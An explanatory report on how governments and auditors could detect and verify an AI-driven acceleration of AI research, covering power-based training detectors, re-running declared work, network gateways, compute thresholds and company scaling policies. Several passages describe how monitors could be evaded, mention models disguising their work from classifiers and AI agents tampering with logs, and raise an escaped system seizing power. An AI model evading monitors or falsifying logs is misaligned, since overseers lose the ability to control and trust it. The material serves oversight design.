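| Physical sensors, plus re-running of declared work | Whether the declared work is genuine and adds up to the chips' total | Little from a slow power meter, nearly everything from re-running | Researchers have tested sensors on single chips. Re-running needs computers that both sides trust |
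| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Whatever staff report | Ready |
| Interviews | Contradictions between different people's accounts | Whatever staff reveal | Ready |
| National intelligence | Secret work or secret sites | Potentially anything | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three layers are the most available, but they only work if someone knows about the violation and reveals it, deliberately or by accident. They would get weaker as AI took over research, because a secret project would need fewer people.

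### Re-running declared work

Many later proposals build on Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. Scher and Thiergart describe the basic idea: the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier repeats part of it on computers that both sides trust. For a training run, the check could go like this:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves snapshots of the model's parameters and records which data it used in which order.
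2. It gives the verifier a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
3. The verifier picks a few stretches of the run at random, and the operator sends the full records for those stretches to the trusted computers.
4. The computers start from one snapshot, repeat the training and check whether they arrive at the next.

Repeating a whole training run to check it would take as much compute as the original. Even then, according to *SciCheck* (2026), an honest second run from a different random start would end with different parameters. A verifier can instead repeat a few training steps from a known starting point, which gives the same results apart from small rounding differences. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hawkeye* that the same computation can give different numbers on different hardware, or on the same hardware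 if it schedules the work differently. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small mismatches without letting a cheat exploit that tolerance.

Random checks are efficient because the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 5% of the records false, 60 checks would give a 95% chance. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance even if only one record in a thousand were false.

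Random checks can't find work that the operator left out of the register, so the verifier also has to add up the declared chip-hours and compare the total with the site's capacity. Even if the declared work accounts for 95% of the compute at the 50-megawatt site in the earlier example, the other 5% could reach Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP for a training run in about 15 days. Small experiments would be much easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than about 10^21 FLOP to develop, an amount the undeclared 5% could supply in 22 minutes.

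Re-running also exposes the operator's most valuable secrets, since the trusted computers need its code, data and parameters. Those computers could report only whether the work matched, but both sides would have to believe that nothing else leaked. Scher and Thiergart think in some futures governments would guard this information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. A cryptographic proof could show that the operator did the declared calculations without handing over its code, data or parameters, but *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as too resource-intensive for routine use on large models.

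### Reading the power supply

Chips draw power in different patterns during training and inference. In each training step, a chip processes some data, works out how the parameters should change and updates them. The update puts less load on the chip than the other two stages, and inference has no equivalent stage. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They trained a classifier on five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

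*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the chip's own sensor readings instead. Collecting these adds little overhead, but they pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could forge them.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for training in a whole facility's power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. A meter that takes two readings a second would be fast enough to follow it.

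*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which the verifier records only the permitted work and software flags anything that looks different. The verifier therefore needs no examples of prohibited training and doesn't have to guess how someone might disguise it.

| Trial in 2026 | Tested on | Without disguise | Against the hardest disguise tested |
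|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | Detected 43% of training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Detected 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October | Simulated data | Detected at least 96% of training runs | Detected as little as 27% in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |
| Kimpson, November | One H200 | Detected at least 99.9% of recordings | Detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference |

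The results are good for such young methods, but a real data centre would be a much harder test. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip running a tiny model. At that rate, monitoring all 38,000 chips at the 50-megawatt site would produce about 4,300 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is far too few for a reliable estimate. The verifier would have to monitor a sample of chips or combine their signals. A single meter for the whole facility would avoid this problem, but nobody has yet tested the October method on a real facility, and other machines with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

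Kimpson's method also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor raised false alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so a verifier would soon notice the mistake. If an operator corrupted the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

Hiding training at least takes extra time or compute. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried made training take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute. That might put off a company in a close race, but a government determined to cheat could tolerate the delay and extra compute. Scher and Thiergart think verification should aim to make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long.

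A slow power meter reveals few trade secrets, but a fast probe on a chip's cable may reveal more. Other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover details of a model's design and even its parameters. Companies would therefore have good reason to want the slowest sensor that works.

### Taps and limits on the network

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for all the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would hash everything that enters or leaves and send the verifier only the hashes, while the operator kept the original data. If the verifier later asked about a hash, the operator would have to send the original to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the verifier. The operator could monitor the line carrying the hashes to make sure it carried nothing else. Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect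 a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre unnoticed. That should work better for a large model's parameters than for a research idea, which might fit into a few lines of code. The gateway wouldn't prevent the secret work itself, or help if the company used the results on the same site.

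Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that needs no access to code. Technicians would divide the chips into small groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Each group could still answer text questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors and cameras would make sure nobody changed the cables. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and might be one of the best options if countries needed verification soon. The slow connections could interfere with legitimate work, though, since images and video need much more bandwidth than text.

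### Chips that report on themselves

Some AI chips can already check that they start up with approved software and keep data encrypted while working on it. A chip can also use a private key stored inside it to sign a statement about the code it is running, a process called attestation. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually give the most precise evidence. But anyone who extracted the key could forge the statements, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand attacks by the most capable states. A verifier would also have to trust everyone who designed and made the chip.

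Another proposal is a meter that counts the FLOP a chip performs. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, so they offer little protection against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Even a perfect meter would not show what the computation was for.

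A faster option would be to put each existing chip in a tamper-proof box with a small secure processor that monitors it. The box would destroy the chip if anyone broke in. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and making and fitting the boxes another year.

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for treaties were the least mature. Some of the ratings may already be out of date. In April, for example, Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms, but Kimpson and colleagues have since supplied some figures.

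### Why training detectors would miss automated research

All four power trials tested whether a chip was training, but much of reinforcement learning is inference. Kimpson counts a five-second recording as training only if it contains a complete parameter update. If a company used some chips to generate attempts and others to update the model, a sensor on the first group might never record an update.

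Automated research is even harder to recognise, because AI researchers run on inference, as a customer's chatbot does. Only their experiments might involve training, and these can be small. If the company in the earlier example ran AI researchers on all 320,000 chips it took from customers, even a perfect training detector could show no change.

Limits on bandwidth have the same weakness. A group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP a day, enough for four experiments of 10^21 FLOP each. Neighbouring groups could run the AIs that designed those experiments.

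A verifier would probably have to examine the content of the work to tell AI research from work for customers. Scher suggests running automated classifiers on every prompt, output and instance of tool use. Many AI companies already do this to catch other kinds of misuse, so checking for AI research too would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to an outsider that the classifiers covered all the company's inference, or that the models weren't disguising their work. The classifiers would also have to scan customers' private conversations, though they could report only suspected violations.

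Outsiders might get a clue from the amount of traffic, without reading any of it. Customers' requests come from outside the data centre, while AI researchers can do nearly all their work inside it. A company that moved two-thirds of its customer chips to research might therefore send out much less data. But it could keep up the volume by answering each request with less compute, or by sending meaningless traffic.

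Scher also suggests reviewing the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A company could develop a better algorithm in secret, but it would probably have to use it in a large run to get the full benefit, and inspectors are most likely to be monitoring the largest data centres. This check would happen after much of the research was over, but possibly before the new model was finished.

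### The proposal for a verification consortium

IFP considers none of these technologies mature and estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on them, by some optimistic measures. It wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to lead an AI Verification Consortium with industry. The consortium would set goals and deadlines, pay for research and give developers hardware to experiment on. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

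The plan includes a contest to test whether cheating can be detected. Each team would get a small cluster of under a megawatt and sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest would address a weakness of the power trials, in which researchers mostly tried to detect disguises they had invented themselves.

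IFP also wants the consortium to build a fully verifiable data centre, probably through a series of pilot projects. Sensors, taps and trusted computers that work separately in a laboratory may interfere with each other, slow down the chips or cost too much in a real data centre. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat the system before anyone relied on it. IFP thinks governments without such tools might be able to agree only on a complete pause, because they couldn't check compliance with anything subtler.

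### What auditors could do now

IFP thinks a government may already be able to enforce limits within its own borders, because it can threaten legal action. An auditor could ask an AI company for the quota tables and scheduler logs that show how much compute goes to research. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider also has records, because it tracks chip-hours, chip types and often power draw for billing. A company that falsified its logs would then have to explain why they didn't match its bills. The bills wouldn't show what the work was for, so the auditor would still need the company's job records and interviews with staff.

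Most of this has precedents. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. American chief executives have to certify their companies' financial reports and can face criminal penalties if they lie. A US programme offers financial whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

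METR's work at Anthropic was a voluntary version of such an audit, and Anthropic was able to drop the planned check of how it divided its compute. An auditor with legal powers could require that check. So far, according to Ansari, compute rules in the European Union and the United States have relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. Penalties for people would not deter AI agents that might tamper with the logs.

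### What rival states would still need

Rival governments can't rely on each other's courts, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. They would need computers that both trusted to re-run work, sensors and taps that both had examined, and some assurance that neither had large undeclared sites. IFP expects that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would have to fall back on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

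Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips within a year. Cameras could then show that nobody had moved a chip or changed a cable, but neither the cameras nor the count would reveal what the chips were calculating. If doubts remained, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator switch the chips off, because inspectors can easily confirm that a chip without power isn't doing research.

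## Could the acceleration happen without extra chips or power?

AI research could probably speed up a good deal on chips that companies already own, and this is the strongest objection to watching for an intelligence explosion through chips, buildings and electricity. It is much less certain that research could keep accelerating on those chips. Some estimates suggest it could and others suggest it couldn't, and many of them leave out the compute that researchers need for experiments. If a shortage of that compute holds research back, an explosion is less likely, and limiting compute would be a more effective way to slow one.

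Forethought points out that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or training compute, and that rapid software progress would soon make these measures outdated. It estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. Progress after that would depend on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

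### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year (1.33 doublings), while research staff grew about 2.4-fold (1.24 doublings). Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07, barely above the tipping point.

Forethought and *Efficiency vs Capability* also collect estimates from other fields:

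| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |
| Linear programming (used for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition, three estimates | 1.2–1.4 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | – |
| Language models, another estimate | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |
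| Algorithms in general | about 4 | – |

The last row shows how rough some of these estimates are. Its figure of 4 comes from dividing the typical algorithm's 28% yearly improvement on large problems by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year. Forethought says to treat that estimate with particular caution.

Forethought starts with a best guess of 1 to 4, because most of the estimates leave out gains from fine-tuning, scaffolding and entirely new abilities. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress happened while compute was growing rapidly. Both adjustments are judgement calls, and the final range includes everything from a fizzle to an explosion.

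*Efficiency vs Capability* adds a second condition. Models also have to take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, or the tasks left to humans will slow progress. This condition looks easier to satisfy, with a central estimate of 3.45 against a required 1. Both conditions held in 49% of cases when the inputs were drawn at random from their plausible ranges. That isn't a 49% chance of an explosion, because the ranges come from noisy historical data and the model leaves out compute for experiments. How fast AI is becoming more efficient accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other input.

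In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while humans are still involved. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where raising a model's score by one point with fixed training compute takes software that is roughly 15% more efficient. They assume an r of 1, so the loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

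Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over roughly that period Anthropic's staff went from little measurable benefit to a reported fourfold speed-up. They think fourfold is very likely too high, so the gain may be well below 9%, but they also think it has been rising. If the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's October polls were spread over the same 16 points, the gain would be almost exactly at the threshold. However, the October model was probably more than 16 points ahead, and making staff faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount.

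### Experiments need chips

An AI company with a million automated researchers would soon have more ideas than it had the compute to test. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how easily research labour can replace compute. If the two are substitutes, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments and predicting more of the results. If they are complements, extra researchers would mostly be waiting for compute to run their experiments.

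Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input can't replace the other at all and rises as replacement gets easier. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at the start, and the company then adds AI researchers without adding compute for experiments. The first three columns of results show research output as a multiple of its starting level:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour | Output lost if experiment compute is then halved, at 100 times the labour |
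|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 40% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit | 29% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit | 5% |

The best-known attempt to measure the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, produced two opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies divided their spending as the relative prices of labour and compute changed. As compute became cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that it seemed to be replacing labour, which makes the two strong substitutes on this measure. But the experiments also grew, because researchers wanted to test ideas on models close in size to the newest ones. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero. The data cover only a few companies and involve a lot of guesswork,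 and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Forethought suggests several ways around a shortage of compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also work on fine-tuning and scaffolding, which need less compute, or run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

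The first of these is weaker than it looks. If a company uses better algorithms to train a more capable model on the same chips, a full-scale experiment still takes as many chips as before. Extrapolating from smaller experiments can also fail. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Small experiments can also miss ideas that help only larger models. For example, training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time.

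A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and compute has a weight of two-thirds in research, leaving one-third for labour. This is roughly in line with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research output by only 26% (2^(1/3)). Progress accelerates only if

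r × 1/3 > 1,

so r has to be above 3. Most of the central estimates in the table fall short of that. Even the higher figure for language models, 1.9, comes down to 0.63. With the weights in the formula that Tadepalli borrowed, 55% for labour and 45% for compute, r would have to be above 1.8, and 1.9 would just be enough.

Epoch AI describes another bottleneck, which is that some improvements bring their full benefit only in large training runs. In one set of experiments, replacing an older kind of language model with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If much of past software progress came from using a few such inventions at larger and larger scales, progress would slow once training compute stopped growing. The evidence for this comes mainly from one paper, which extrapolates from small experiments by about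 five orders of magnitude. Better training data may explain much of the progress instead, and AI systems might be able to keep improving data without more chips.

Nobody has seen what happens at a leading company when compute stays fixed. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Historical data therefore can't be used to separate the contribution of more researchers from that of more chips. A company could separate them by randomly giving its research teams different amounts of compute, but Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

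Even a real bottleneck might allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows that a standard formula, with an elasticity of 0.83, lets software progress become about 30 times faster before compute prevents any further speed-up. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulated progress after full automation with a fixed stock of chips. It found that AI progress over the first year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as in recent years, and possibly more than 10 times. The paper assumes that automation immediately speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and puts the chance that it then accelerates further at about 60%. If experiments limit research as tightly as Whitfill and Wu's second measure suggests, the immediate speed-up would be much smaller.

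### When compute limits work as a brake

The last column of the elasticity table shows how much research output falls when the compute for experiments is halved. Output halves if labour can't replace compute, but falls by only 5% at an elasticity of 2, because there are so many AI researchers that the company can manage with fewer experiments. This dispute matters for policy because a limit on experiments would work best where an explosion was already least likely.

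A limit on all of a company's research compute would be more reliable, because automated researchers run on chips too. Halving the chips for both experiments and AI researchers would roughly halve research output in every row. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, though, because outsiders struggle to tell automated research from work for customers.

Halving output wouldn't necessarily stop an explosion. In the r = 1.5 example from the first section, each doubling would take twice as long, but would still be quicker than the last. The formula would reach its impossible endpoint after 29 months instead of 14.5. That would give people more time to respond, but the company would have to keep reducing its research compute to hold progress at a steady pace.

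*Efficiency vs Capability* suggests limiting efficiency gains instead. At its central estimate, reducing r by about 6% would prevent an explosion. But r could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.5, so a 6% reduction might be unnecessary or far too small. The paper doesn't explain how a regulator could stop researchers from finding more efficient methods.

### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Many rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

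Software progress weakens such a threshold because developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. An older estimate put the annual saving at a factor of 3. Epoch AI's best guess is now a factor of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The last column below shows the size of site needed to finish the training in 76 days, which is how long the 50-megawatt site in the earlier example would take to perform 10^26 FLOP.

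| Annual software progress | Compute needed after two years to match a 10^26 FLOP model | Site needed, with H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 12.5 MW |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.6 MW |
| 10 times | 10^24 FLOP | 0.5 MW |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.02 MW |

The best guess is that the threshold falls by a factor of 100 in two years. The training could then happen at a site far smaller than satellites can reliably identify. Even at the older rate of 3, the site would be below 10 megawatts.

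These numbers describe catching up with an existing model, which is easier than building the first one. Some of the savings come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. A 10^26 threshold could therefore still cover the companies that reach a dangerous ability first, but not those that copy it two years later.

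Tracking training compute won't always reveal a more capable model. Epoch AI (2025) reported that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable.

Running a model for longer also weakens the threshold, because the extra compute is inference and doesn't count toward the training total. A model that reasons for an hour can solve problems it can't solve in a minute. Caputo doubts that the EU's wording, "cumulative compute used for training", covers such gains unless it is stretched quite far. A company could train a model just below the threshold and make up the difference by giving it more time on each task. Each answer would cost more, which might be too expensive for a popular chatbot but worthwhile for a research project.

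Splitting a training run between sites mostly affects enforcement, because the run still takes 10^26 FLOP but inspectors have to discover that the sites are working on it together. Ten 5-megawatt sites could do the work of the 50-megawatt site in the same 76 days if the connections between them caused no delay. If slow connections wasted 30% of the computing time, the run would take 109 days, which a patient developer could accept.

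Rules that apply to each facility separately are easier to avoid. The revoked US order also covered data centres capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The 50-megawatt site has 38,000 H100s, so it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run without reaching the facility threshold.

Regulators could lower a compute threshold every year to keep up with software progress, but they would need to know how fast that progress is. Estimates differ so much that the right threshold after two years could be anywhere from 4 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Setting it too low would cover many ordinary models and developers. Annual updates would also come too late during an intelligence explosion.

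### What a slow decision costs

In the r = 1.5 example, the first four doublings of software take 3, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.5 months. If an alarm sounds at the end of the first doubling and officials take six months to decide what to do, software doubles three more times before they act. By then it is about nine times as good as when the alarm sounded, and the next doubling is about five weeks away.

If the improvements apply equally to training, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the time of the alarm would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 by the time of the decision six months later. A compute threshold set on the day of the alarm would become as outdated in those six months as it would in two years at the older rate of threefold improvement per year.

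A compute bottleneck would make delay much less costly. The last column below keeps r at 1.5 but gives compute a weight of two-thirds in research, as in the earlier calculation:

| Time from alarm to action | Software improvement with no compute bottleneck | Software improvement with a compute bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 9 times | 2.8 times |
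| 9 months | 94 times | 4.2 times |

The two cases are almost the same in the first month, so officials could spend a few weeks checking the evidence without losing much. But they probably still wouldn't know which case they were in, and by the time the difference was obvious, they might already have lost most of their chance to act.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Research can speed up sharply without starting an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the software than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. Efficiency doubles, perhaps within weeks, but then the other process accounts for nearly all the cost and progress stalls. Similarly, if code already uses half of a chip's potential, AI can at most double its speed. In research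 output, such a spurt would look much like the start of an explosion.

An explosion could also begin without the usual warning signs. If AI became far better at improving algorithms but made little progress in other kinds of work, general benchmarks, the wider economy and the company's electricity use might all look normal.

A stricter test reduces false alarms but misses more explosions. Suppose AI companies experience 100 sudden jumps in research output, and 10 of them are the start of an explosion. A sensitive test that catches 80% of the explosions and wrongly flags 20% of the other jumps would raise 8 true alarms and 18 false ones, and miss 2 explosions. A stricter test that catches 50% and wrongly flags 5% would raise 5 true alarms and 4 or 5 false ones, and miss 5 explosions. These numbers are invented. The real ones are unknown because no company has yet been through an explosion.

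A false alarm could be expensive. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI. If more than half of that still goes to research, a three-month pause in research could idle over $5 billion of compute at one company, though it could recover some of that by using the chips to serve customers. The pause would also delay useful discoveries, and a rival that didn't stop might take the lead. People might also take the next alarm less seriously.

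A missed alarm could do far more harm than a false one, and the harm might be permanent. Forethought warns that extremely dangerous abilities could appear before anyone had suitable safeguards, and that a company might notice the acceleration too late to start introducing them. A company can restart research after an unnecessary pause, but it may be unable to regain control of an escaped system or take back an advantage that someone has already used to seize power.

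Missing an explosion would do much more harm than pausing unnecessarily, so fairly weak evidence is enough to justify a pause. If it would do 20 times as much harm, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of an explosion is above about 5% (1 in 21). If a shorter pause did a tenth as much harm as a full one and gave the same protection, it would be worthwhile above about 0.5%. But a short pause protects people only if they can use the time to find out what is happening and extend the pause if necessary.

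## Who has to raise the alarm, and at what point?

As of December 2026, the duty to raise the alarm about an intelligence explosion falls mostly on the company where it would happen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written down how much automation of AI research would worry them, but each company measures its own progress and decides its own response. The main AI laws in California and the European Union don't require a company to report that its research has sped up. If the executives kept quiet, the news would probably have to come from an outside reviewer they had invited in, or from an employee willing to risk their job.

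### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has the most detailed threshold. The table gives OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's two levels come from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company and level | Threshold | What follows | Who decides |
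|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause | Tighter security, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, outside review | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, High | As much help as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security, and safeguards before release | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group |
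| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Tighter security for the model's parameters | Internal safety councils |
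| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Still tighter security, and a written safety argument before large-scale internal use | The same |

Anthropic's second test measures the pace of progress, not the productivity of its staff. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. At double that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold gain. The baseline pace must have held for at least three generations of models.

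In July, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold requires a trend towards still faster progress. Suppose research would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy ideas had run out, but AI kept it at the old pace. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, even though AI had doubled the rate. That makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway loop, but it means a company could come to depend almost entirely on AI to do its research without crossing its own threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

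One part of OpenAI's test for its Critical level is progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months." If that means three months, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that this part was met. The other part, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but people would have to agree on what counts as such a scientist.

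### How the companies decide whether they have crossed

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had already mastered most of the company's tests, so the answer rested mainly on the staff survey mentioned earlier, which covered only 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

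The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, again because models had become too capable for its best tests. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the rating at low and judged the model "well below" its human researchers. METR's own testing was consistent with that assessment. By October, nobody could say for certain whether the company had crossed the line.

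OpenAI relies more on tests. In one, models try to find 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts below the company's indicative threshold for High. In other tests, models try to speed up the training of a small language model or improve an existing model within five hours. The system card also places two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, below High.

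OpenAI announced its automated research intern in the same month. An intern that carries out well-defined tasks isn't necessarily as useful as a mid-career engineer, so both positions can be true. But the positions are close enough that a different team looking at the same models might have declared the High threshold crossed.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's stricter first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that unilateral commitment with one that depends on what its competitors do.

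Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures, and it would delay until its own were at least as good. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it hasn't promised to.

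It argues that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the old text specifically allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

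The argument about rivals is reasonable, but the new conditions will be hard to meet. Companies keep their best models to themselves for months, so Anthropic could rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was close. It acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell whether the conditions apply. Neither promise is likely to bind it in a close race, which is when people would most want a pause.

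Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

### The one threshold that a company declared crossed

The one Critical threshold that OpenAI declared crossed in 2026 was for hacking. In August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a new model. On 3 September it confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level and released the model the same day, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

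Before the release, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored all its tool use and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. The company paused any work that didn't meet the new rules until the work complied. This shows that a company can raise an alarm within a day and change how it works soon afterwards, and that "Critical" doesn't have to mean a long halt.

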